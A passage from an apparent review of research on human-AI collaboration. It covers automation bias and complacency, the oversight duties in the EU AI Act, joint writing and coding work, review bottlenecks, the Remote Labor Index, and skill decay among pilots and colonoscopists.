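| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
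|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but only the first is strong. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made things worse.

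Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the screening clinic, that is the step from software that estimates the chance of cancer to software that recommends a recall. Across experiments that spanned this step, tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers' explanation is that people remember their own choices better than choices made for them, so an operator who still picks the actions stays familiar with the system. This is plausible, but the figure should be treated with caution because only two of the six experiments that spanned the step measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, including the space-capsule study by Manzey and colleagues.

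In one of the 18 experiments, which Wickens describes in detail, participants moved a simulated NASA robotic arm towards a target. Some steered by hand, some steered along a guidance line on the screen, and some let an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials after training, but on the seventh it used wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. The warning that should have sounded near an obstacle also failed. The autopilot had produced the best results until then, but the worst on the seventh trial. The guidance line improved performance less on ordinary trials but reduced it very little when the line was wrong.

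### Nuclear crews in a simulator

The human factors researchers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that any of this applied to skilled professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone but students. Those four showed no consistent pattern. On routine work, more automation helped airline pilots, made no difference to air traffic controllers or one group of military personnel, and worsened the performance of another military group.

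*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures, and situation awareness went up.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied in 2020 that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the aid itself. In the simulator, a valve failed while the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have revealed a trade-off between performance in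 routine operation and performance during failures. Its measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. And when the experimenters asked the operators directly whether automation left them out of the loop, the answers followed the pattern the lumberjack effect predicts.

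The reply succeeds as a defence, but it does not supply the missing evidence that the trade-off holds for experts in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open. The simulator result is still useful to someone who runs a plant. Equipment breaks often enough to matter, and crews with more computer help showed no sign of handling a faulty valve worse, though there were too few crews to rule out a modest loss.

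### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency* is the failure to keep checking a machine that usually works, and it can lead to automation bias. A doctor who stops looking at scans because the AI has been right all month is complacent. The doctor then shows automation bias if they accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI or overlook a tumour because the AI did not circle it.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured this with ChatGPT-4o in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted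 the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

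The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better without it. It does show that bad advice leads to worse answers than good advice, but that would be true to some extent of anyone who sensibly listens to a source that is usually right. According to Ethan Mollick on Big Think, an experiment at the consulting firm BCG did compare people working with and without AI. The researchers picked a business problem they expected the AI to get wrong. Consultants solved it 84% of the time by themselves and 60% to 70% of the time with the AI.

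People also make the opposite mistake of overriding an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics calls this *algorithm aversion* and reports that about three-quarters of the studies on the subject have found it. It is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Agarwal and colleagues saw it in radiologists. The same doctor can override several correct recommendations and later accept a wrong one, so telling that doctor to trust the AI less would reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong overrides.

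### The recruiters who fell asleep

The 2022 experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is probably the best-known evidence that a better AI makes people careless. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each, the first 12 as practice, and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three versions, and their instructions stated how accurate their version was.

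The figures below come from the study's main regressions. The "perfect" AI simply reported the right answer.

| Recruiters' help | AI alone | Recruiters with that help | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| "Perfect" AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the stronger AI relied on it and stopped paying attention, so a firm might get better decisions by giving its staff a worse AI. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick spread a stronger version of the story, writing that users of the good AI "became lazy, careless, and less skilled" and made worse decisions than people with a poor AI or none. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard presented the study as foundational research in 2026.

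The table doesn't support the popular version. Recruiters with the stronger AI were slightly more accurate than those without AI. The one-point gap between recruiters with the stronger AI and those with the weaker AI could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was clearer when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence, but still borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

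The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, and this difference is the source of the "nearly 40% less effort" that Agarwal and colleagues cite. But that figure compares recruiters who had the stronger AI, who took 19 seconds, with those who had the weaker one, who took 30. Recruiters with no AI took 20 seconds, so the stronger AI hardly changed how long people spent, while the weaker one added ten seconds, perhaps because they kept stopping to decide whether to believe it. The number of clicks they made to uncover information did not differ significantly.

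Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that the recruiters with the stronger AI weren't asleep. If they had approved everything it recommended, they would have been right 85% of the time, but they were right 74% of the time because they kept intervening. Recruiters got 15% of their decisions wrong even with an AI that made no mistakes. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of looking for ways to keep them alert.

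Collins also doubts the experiment's main comparison. The instructions said one AI performed "very well" and the other "well", and their wording differed in several similar ways, so nobody can tell whether recruiters reacted to the accuracy figures or to the wording. Collins expects that a repeat of the experiment would not find the difference in accuracy, but is more hopeful that it would find the difference in time.

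The case for removing the recruiters is convincing for their task, where one test score defined a good candidate and the AI's accuracy was known. But few employers hire on a single score, and few know how often their software is right about the people it rejects. The study suggests that people who can override an AI will do so too often, even after being told how accurate it is, but it is only weak evidence for buying a worse AI.

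### Remedies

Transparency is among the best-supported remedies. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes it as making the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly observable on the screen. Wickens reports a test in which 48 people with experience in air traffic control used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would put an aircraft in conflict with another nearby. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the traffic from the side, with altitudes, unlike an ordinary radar screen, which shows it from above. The first failure hurt performance in both groups, but much less in the group with the extra display. That group also did slightly better while the aid was working.

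The display worked by showing people the situation itself, so they could see the conflict, without explaining the aid's reasoning. Explanations have a poorer record, making no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. A clinic that wants its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes should probably show them the current scan beside last year's before paying for written explanations of the AI's answers.

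A warning about the particular case can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the light. It also raises the question of whether doctors needed to review every recommendation. If three other models can detect bad recommendations, the software could withhold them, or send only the red cases to a doctor with enough time to study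 them.

Making doctors decide before they see the AI's answer, as many people first suggest, guarantees one independent judgement. But in the analysis of 52 clinical studies, clinicians gained less from AI when they committed themselves first than when they saw the case and the output together. Because this compares average performance across different studies, it is weak evidence about how many AI errors each arrangement catches. Still, it gives no reason to expect a large benefit from deciding first, and people who already give their own evidence too much weight may cling to their judgement harder once they have written it down. Deciding first is more reliably useful as a measurement, because it gives the clinic a running record of how its doctors perform unaided and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

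In the flight simulator study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, handing the task back to people for ten minutes made them significantly better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge had similarly proposed in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or get simulator practice where that was impractical.

The most direct way to help reviewers stay vigilant is to plant test errors in the AI's output. If the AI makes one mistake in a thousand, a reviewer who sees 400 outputs an hour meets a real error every two and a half hours. Planting one error in every 50 outputs would add eight an hour. However, the case for doing this rests more on reasoning than on trials, and Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the apparent failure rate because operators would stop trusting the system. Software could reduce that loss of trust by revealing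 each planted error as soon as the reviewer responds to it, so that nobody blames the AI for it. But some reviewers might then learn to spot only the planted errors.

Planted errors let an organisation measure how good its supervision is, even if they don't make anyone more attentive. A reviewer who catches 120 of 200 planted errors has a detection rate of about 60%, give or take seven percentage points, which the organisation couldn't calculate from a log of approvals.

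### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

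These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring. The 2028 date applies to AI in products other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so the screening clinic's software would normally fall under this date.

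The two articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well. They do not set a minimum time per decision, so a company could train its reviewer, provide a stop button and still expect 400 approvals an hour. The part about automation bias calls for awareness, but the Pakistani trial suggests that awareness may not be enough. Its doctors had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question it, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points.

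This kind of oversight is most likely to work when failures are obvious and slow, and the supervisor has time to notice them and the power to switch the system off. It is much less likely to catch single wrong answers from a system that is usually right. When the AI is more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule each decision will often lower overall accuracy, as it did with the recruiters. The Act is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so some lost accuracy could be acceptable if supervisors reliably stopped the worst errors, but neither article requires anyone to measure whether they do.

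## Joint work on writing, coding and other open-ended tasks

A person and an AI working together are more likely to produce something neither would have made alone when the task is open-ended, as in much office work, including writing, programming, design and planning. A doctor who receives an AI's assessment of a scan can accept or overrule it, but someone who receives an AI's draft of a report can also keep some paragraphs, rewrite others, ask for different openings and restore sentences they deleted earlier.

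### Why producing differs from deciding

On a true-or-false question, a person and an AI working together can at best be right whenever one of them would be right alone. On a report, they can do better than either would alone at every point, because they can combine the strengths of both versions. Suppose a person's market report would score 9 out of 10 for facts and 5 for prose, and an AI's would score 5 and 9. Both average 7, but a report with the person's facts and the AI's prose could score 9 on each. One party's draft may also give the other an idea that neither would have had otherwise.

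A person and an AI can also pass work back and forth. If an outline has a gap, the person can fix it before the AI writes 3,000 words from it. This freedom to revise may explain why pairs did better on creative tasks than on decisions in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review.

Each exchange with the AI takes time because the person has to read its output and explain what is wrong with it. Open-ended work also has no single correct answer, so researchers usually have to rely on human raters, who may reward polish.

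### What the consultants' reports looked like

The BCG experiment, in which AI made consultants worse at one business problem, illustrates the danger of polished AI output. It used the April 2023 version of GPT-4 and had two halves. In the first, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, from the first concept to the press release. Graders scored the work of consultants with AI 30% to 34% higher than the work of those without it. The consultants with AI also finished more of the 18 assignments and reached the last one about a quarter sooner.

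In the second half, 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders changed the answer. AI made consultants worse at this problem. An introduction to prompting did not appear to help. Of the consultants given GPT-4 and the introduction, 60% solved the problem, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 alone, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

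Other graders, who did not know the right answer, rated how clear and well argued the recommendations were. Consultants with AI scored 18% to 25% higher, and the advantage held among those who recommended the wrong brand. A manager reading reports written with AI would therefore have had more wrong ones to catch, and on average these would have been more convincing than wrong reports written without AI.

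The gain in the first half included more creative ideas as well as better writing. Product design students with footwear experience rated the shoe ideas only for creativity and were told to ignore spelling and grammar. They still preferred the ideas of consultants who had AI, but only by 12% to 14%.

### One person with AI against two people

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could do some of what a colleague does, such as supplying ideas and criticism. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day on a real problem from their business unit, alone or with a partner, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know who had used AI rated the proposals.

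| Who did the work | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. With AI, a second person added almost nothing to average quality. The second person may still have helped to produce outstanding proposals, since pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI. The evidence for that difference is borderline (*p* = 0.06), and the evidence for a difference between pairs with and without AI is weaker (*p* = 0.19). A company looking for one excellent product might still reasonably choose pairs with AI, because it will discard most of the proposals.

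AI also provided some of the benefit of bringing the two departments together. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI.

Proposals written with AI were much longer. For people working alone, they ran to nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues doubt that the extra length swayed the experts, because length and quality were unrelated in proposals written without AI. This is only partly reassuring, since few of those proposals can have been as long as the ones written with AI.

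Participants in the experiment also came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop, and the two steps were measured separately. The ideas were better on average with AI, but people with AI picked their best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random pick. The researchers suggest that AI tends to approve of whatever it is shown, whereas a colleague objects, or that people understand an idea less well if they didn't work it out themselves. The AI groups still ended up with better ideas to develop, because their whole set was better. A team might get more from AI by using it to generate ideas and then choosing among them without it, though the experiment didn't test this.

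### An AI that edits the same page

The consultants and product developers used a chatbot in a separate window. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, built a shared workspace in which an AI agent could do nearly everything a human partner could. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and the rest with an agent based on GPT-4o, which could see the screen, chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but could not submit the finished advertisement. Nobody was told whether their partner was a person or an AI, but nearly everyone with an AI guessed correctly.

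People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than people working in pairs. Because a pair has two workers, one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many advertisements as a pair did. Both members of a pair also had to confirm each submission, which must have slowed them down. Ju and Aral call the agent a partial substitute for a second person. Their experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent contributed.

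People working with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits and sent 56% more messages, and more of these messages were suggestions and instructions rather than small talk. Even so, the agent wrote only 58% of the text, compared with the 50% that a human partner contributes on average.

Raters scored the text from people with agents 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the pictures 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. Better text attracted more clicks, but only about 3.5% more for each extra point. The 0.32-point gain would therefore raise clicks by only about 1%, which is very hard to detect when only 14 people in 10,000 click.

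The field test is a useful check on all the ratings in this literature, because an improvement that raters reliably notice may hardly matter to the people the work was made for. The improvement matters much more if people also produce more items per hour, as they did here.

### Who has the ideas and who runs the work

These experiments compare people with and without AI, or an AI partner with a human one. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared different ways of working with the same AI. On one day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without help. On the next, they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, under an arrangement chosen at random:

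- The student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI drafted and edited the story. The student could accept or reject its text. By the definitions used here, this is a division of tasks.
- The student and the AI did everything together, from the idea to the last edit. This is joint work.
- The AI did everything, and the student could only prompt, accept or reject. The instructions forbade students to offer ideas of their own.

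All three arrangements took about the same time. The stories that students merely approved were the worst. Their change in score from the first day was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than with joint work (*p* = 0.007), and 0.27 points lower than with the divided arrangement (*p* = 0.08). They were also less interesting than the stories the same students had written unaided. Students who had written well on the first day lost the most from merely approving. They were also less satisfied with the AI's help.

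There was no clear difference in quality or time between dividing the work on the story and sharing it. This result deserves more attention than it has had, because almost no other experiment randomly assigns people to divided and joint versions of one task. It suggests that the students' ideas mattered, and that whether they also helped draft the story made little difference. But the result comes from one short task and a model that was weak by 2026 standards. A better model might produce better ideas than most students, in which case keeping the student in charge of the outline would no longer protect the story's quality.

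An AI can also run the work while relying on a person's ideas. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the AI broke the task into steps, tracked them and asked the person for input when necessary. It might ask which of two hotels they preferred, whether they would accept a longer journey to save money, or what a character was afraid of. In the comparison condition, the person ran the work and asked the AI for help as usual. Both conditions used GPT-4o, and each of the 32 participants tried both.

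Sixteen people planned trips with an AI. Their plans scored 87% for keeping to constraints such as the budget when the AI was in charge, and 73% when the person was. Another 16 people wrote story outlines with an AI. Human raters preferred the AI-led outline in 61% of comparisons and the person-led one in 37%, and the writers reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI led. One participant in the travel task described the usual arrangement, in which the person leads, as a management burden.

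Tang and colleagues' AI kept asking people for ideas, whereas the students could not contribute any. This difference may explain why the findings seem to contradict the students' experiment, where letting the AI lead produced the worst stories. Together, the two experiments suggest that a person can leave the coordination to the AI without much loss as long as it still gets their preferences and ideas.

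The second experiment was small, with 15-minute sessions. The AI that led also had instructions to guide people step by step and encourage them, so the gain could be due to better questions just as easily as to the AI leading. Some participants felt they were just going along with the AI. That hardly matters for a holiday plan, but someone responsible for a contract should not realize only at the end that their answers to a series of small questions added up to agreeing to it.

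### When review becomes the bottleneck

In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, students spent 69% less time drafting on the day they had AI, but only 36% less time overall. Editing took longer under all three arrangements. Having done a similar task the day before may explain some of this, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI speeds up one step of a job and leaves the next to a person.

Software shows the same problem on a larger scale. A colleague usually reviews each change to a program before it joins the main code, and the team later bundles many changes into a release for users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either.

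A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A team writes 10 code changes a day and its reviewers have time for 13, so all 10 are approved. With AI, the team writes 28 a day. If the reviewers work as before, they approve 13 and the other 15 join the queue. The team writes 180% more changes but finishes only 30% more. A model that wrote code twice as fast again would lengthen the queue without increasing the amount of finished work.

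*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. This result looks much more positive than the earlier finding, but both can be true.

A pull request is closer to coding than to a product in a customer's hands, so a firm can double its pull requests while the number of finished features rises far less. Some changes wait for other changes, some fix things that nobody had complained about, and some belong to products that the firm never launches. Developers can also split one large change into two if managers watch the number of pull requests.

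A steady rate of reverted changes is good news but a narrow measure of quality. Teams undo a change when it breaks something and somebody notices. They seldom undo clumsy code that works or a feature that nobody uses. Because the total number of changes doubled, a steady rate also means twice as many bad changes for someone to find. A firm that used to make 100 changes and revert 3 would now make 200 in the same time and revert 6.

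The two studies also differ in who took part. A firm that orders its staff to double their output will probably also reorganise its reviewing or accept quicker reviews, but a developer who starts using an AI tool still has the same colleagues, with no more time for reviewing than before.

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue but offset part of the saving. Reviewing faster avoids this but can turn the review into a formality. Software has an advantage over most other work because automated tests can check much of it. A team can accept a change to the colour of a button once the tests pass, and reserve its reviewers for changes to the payment system. Policy reports have no equivalent tests, apart from simple checks such as whether the cited documents exist.

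Even perfect reviewing would not remove every limit. Someone has to decide what is worth building, and users have limited time to try it. The download figures in Demirer and colleagues' study illustrate that developers can release more software without demand for it rising.

### Good results that resemble each other

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that readers rated very short stories as more creative if the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories also resembled one another more. Writers who ask the same model for ideas may get similar ones, which can make their stories less varied as a group even if each story is better than what its writer would have produced alone.

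The effect is easy to miss because writers can't see it in their own stories. A novelist may sensibly accept the AI's suggestion each time, but a publisher loses out when it receives 100 manuscripts about a lighthouse keeper, as does a company that hoped its ten product teams would explore different directions.

Hosanagar and Ahn measured how the similarity of stories depends on the arrangement between people and AI. They used a program to turn each story into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then compared each list with the average list for the other stories in its group. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. They did the same with the stories' genres.

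| How students wrote | Genres per story | Similarity of genres | Similarity of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.45 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Student planned, AI wrote | 3.55 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Together throughout | 3.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| AI did everything, student approved | 4.07 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The AI's own stories mixed the most genres, so each looked adventurous by itself. They were also the most alike, because the AI kept making the same kind of mixture. When students supplied the ideas, the mix of genres was as varied as without AI, though the content was still somewhat more alike. This was the clearest advantage of dividing the work over sharing it in the experiment. Students had already settled on their own idea and outline, so they were less exposed to the AI's first suggestion.

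Ju and Aral found the same loss of variety in advertisements. People working with AI agents produced more uniform text than pairs of people did, and within the AI teams, people who delegated more of the writing produced text that was better but closer to the average. The second finding is a correlation, since people chose how much to delegate. Still, it fits the results from the students' stories, even though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

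At Procter & Gamble, the gap in quality between the best and worst of a participant's five ideas was as large with AI as without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI did not make the work more homogeneous. The gap shows that the ideas still varied in quality, which is useful to a company that will keep only the best. But it can't show whether they differed in content, because five proposals for the same kind of toothbrush can range from poor to excellent.

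All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may offer more varied suggestions, but they could also make finished work more alike if their first suggestions are good enough that people accept them more often. An organisation that needs variety can ask people for their ideas before they use the AI, and can compare the finished pieces with each other as well as rating each one separately. This isn't necessary for instruction manuals or tax letters, because readers are better off when these documents all look the same.

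### When AI completes the whole project

None of these experiments tested the AI working alone. The closest was the group of students who could only approve the AI's stories. The experiments can therefore show augmentation at most, not synergy. In 2023 and 2024, few people would have thought of testing the AI alone, because the models could not complete a project from the brief to the finished files.

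The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and two other leading models on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

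At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first was a waste of time. To see what has changed, suppose a professional charges $300 for a project, and running the AI and having someone check the result costs $50. If the AI fails, the client pays the professional as well.

| AI's success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| AI not used | $300 |
| 2.5% | $343 |
| 21% | $287 |
| 41.3% | $226 |

Under these invented prices, trying the AI first saves money once it succeeds more than one time in six. This divides the work by case, with the AI keeping the projects it does well and a person doing the rest. Nobody else works on a project when the AI succeeds, so as its success rate rises, the AI completes alone more of the projects that people and AI used to share.

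Joint work is most useful on the remaining 59% of projects. The index counts a project as a failure whether the agent delivered unusable work or a nearly finished animation with the wrong logo. If a professional could repair the average failure for $150 instead of starting again, the cost in the last row would fall from $226 to $138. Some failures would take longer to repair than to redo, and the index doesn't report how many.

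The calculation also assumes that the checker can tell good work from bad. In the BCG experiment, graders who didn't know the right answer gave high marks to well-written mistakes. Checking a logo takes seconds, but checking a financial model may take nearly as long as building one, in which case the $50 figure is far too low. As AI completes more projects, more of the remaining human work is saying what the client wants and judging whether they got it. Someone who has never built a financial model will find both difficult.

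## Whether experts lose skills they stop practising

Someone who has built financial models for twenty years can probably judge one that an AI built, but they may no longer be able to after another ten years in which the AI builds them all. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called skill decay. In 1983, Bainbridge predicted it among plant operators, and people now worry about it in many professions that use AI. Much of the direct evidence comes from airline pilots and doctors who perform colonoscopies, and it is mixed.

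### What would prove skill decay

As in the screening clinic, a convincing test must compare the unaided results of experts who worked with AI for a year and similar experts who worked without it. Suppose the share of tumours found falls from 80% to 74% in the AI group and from 80% to 78% in the other group. Something other than AI, perhaps a harder second test, lowered both groups' results by two points, so AI accounts for the other four points of the AI group's decline. A clinic that tested only the AI group would wrongly attribute all six points to AI.

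The cases also have to be comparable, because a doctor will find less disease in healthier patients. And the testers have to rule out lower effort, since a doctor who is used to having a machine catch what they miss may search less carefully even when it is off. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost their AI help after 12 maths problems then solved fewer and skipped more than people who had never had it. That was too soon for them to have forgotten how to do fractions. Effort should recover as soon as a person has a strong reason to try, without the practice needed to restore a decayed skill.

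Experts' ratings of their own skills are a poor substitute for tests. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but on every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

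Airline pilots today fly constantly, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what this does to them. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours in the air, flew a simulator with and without automation. The copilot worked for the experimenters and had instructions not to point out mistakes. These are some of the errors the pilots made without automation:

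| Skill | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying | Off course during the arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hand-flying | More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude during the arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Navigation | Wrong course set for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Navigation | Wrong place for the point where a pilot must give up a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Navigation | Wrong heading after giving up the landing | 6 of 16 |
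| Navigation | Descent below the minimum safe altitude | 3 of 16 |

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though in one hand-flown condition they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they had to break off a landing and climb away. Their navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed the whole arrival and approach without a navigation error.

The experimenters also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the system that would have warned the crew. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots did so at least four times.

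This looks like decay of the more intellectual skills, but the experiment can't prove it, because nobody had tested these pilots when they were younger and there was no comparison group that had kept practising. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the hand-flying. Decay is still a likely explanation, because the pilots all said they had once had considerable training in this kind of navigation and never practised it now.

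Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) concluded in *Flying the Needles* that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills, which seems to contradict the reassuring half of the result above. In their study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. The study compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. *Stirring the Pot*, which sorted pilots into the same four groups, also found that fine-motor skill was related to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

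The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle showing the deviation reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how far pilots strayed, so a pilot whose needle moved halfway to the end would score worse in their study but have no error counted in the other. Haslbeck and Hörmann also tested far more pilots, and could compare those with a lot of recent practice to those with little. The 16 pilots in the earlier study all flew the same long-haul aircraft, so there was no comparison group to reveal whether they had all become slightly worse.

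Pilots' hand-flying can therefore become less precise and still be safe. Automation's contribution to this loss of precision is less clear than the title of *Flying the Needles* suggests. Long-haul pilots land less often than short-haul pilots, so they would get less practice at landing even if they flew every mile by hand. They also fly different aircraft, and the study did not follow any pilots over time.

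### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

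Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on randomly chosen days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

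In the three months before they began using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Over about three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, though there were too few of these to rule out a substantial change.

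On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), also lower than before the AI was introduced. That is odd, because in 20 randomised trials AI had raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average. If the doctors had kept their skills and the AI had helped as expected, the rate would have been well above 30%.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors' own searching got worse and that the AI only partly made up for it. This is possible because the software can mark only what the camera shows, so a doctor who hurries past a fold in the bowel will miss a growth behind it with or without AI. But something unrelated to AI could also have lowered detection whether or not doctors used it, while the AI still helped somewhat. The figures fit both explanations, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

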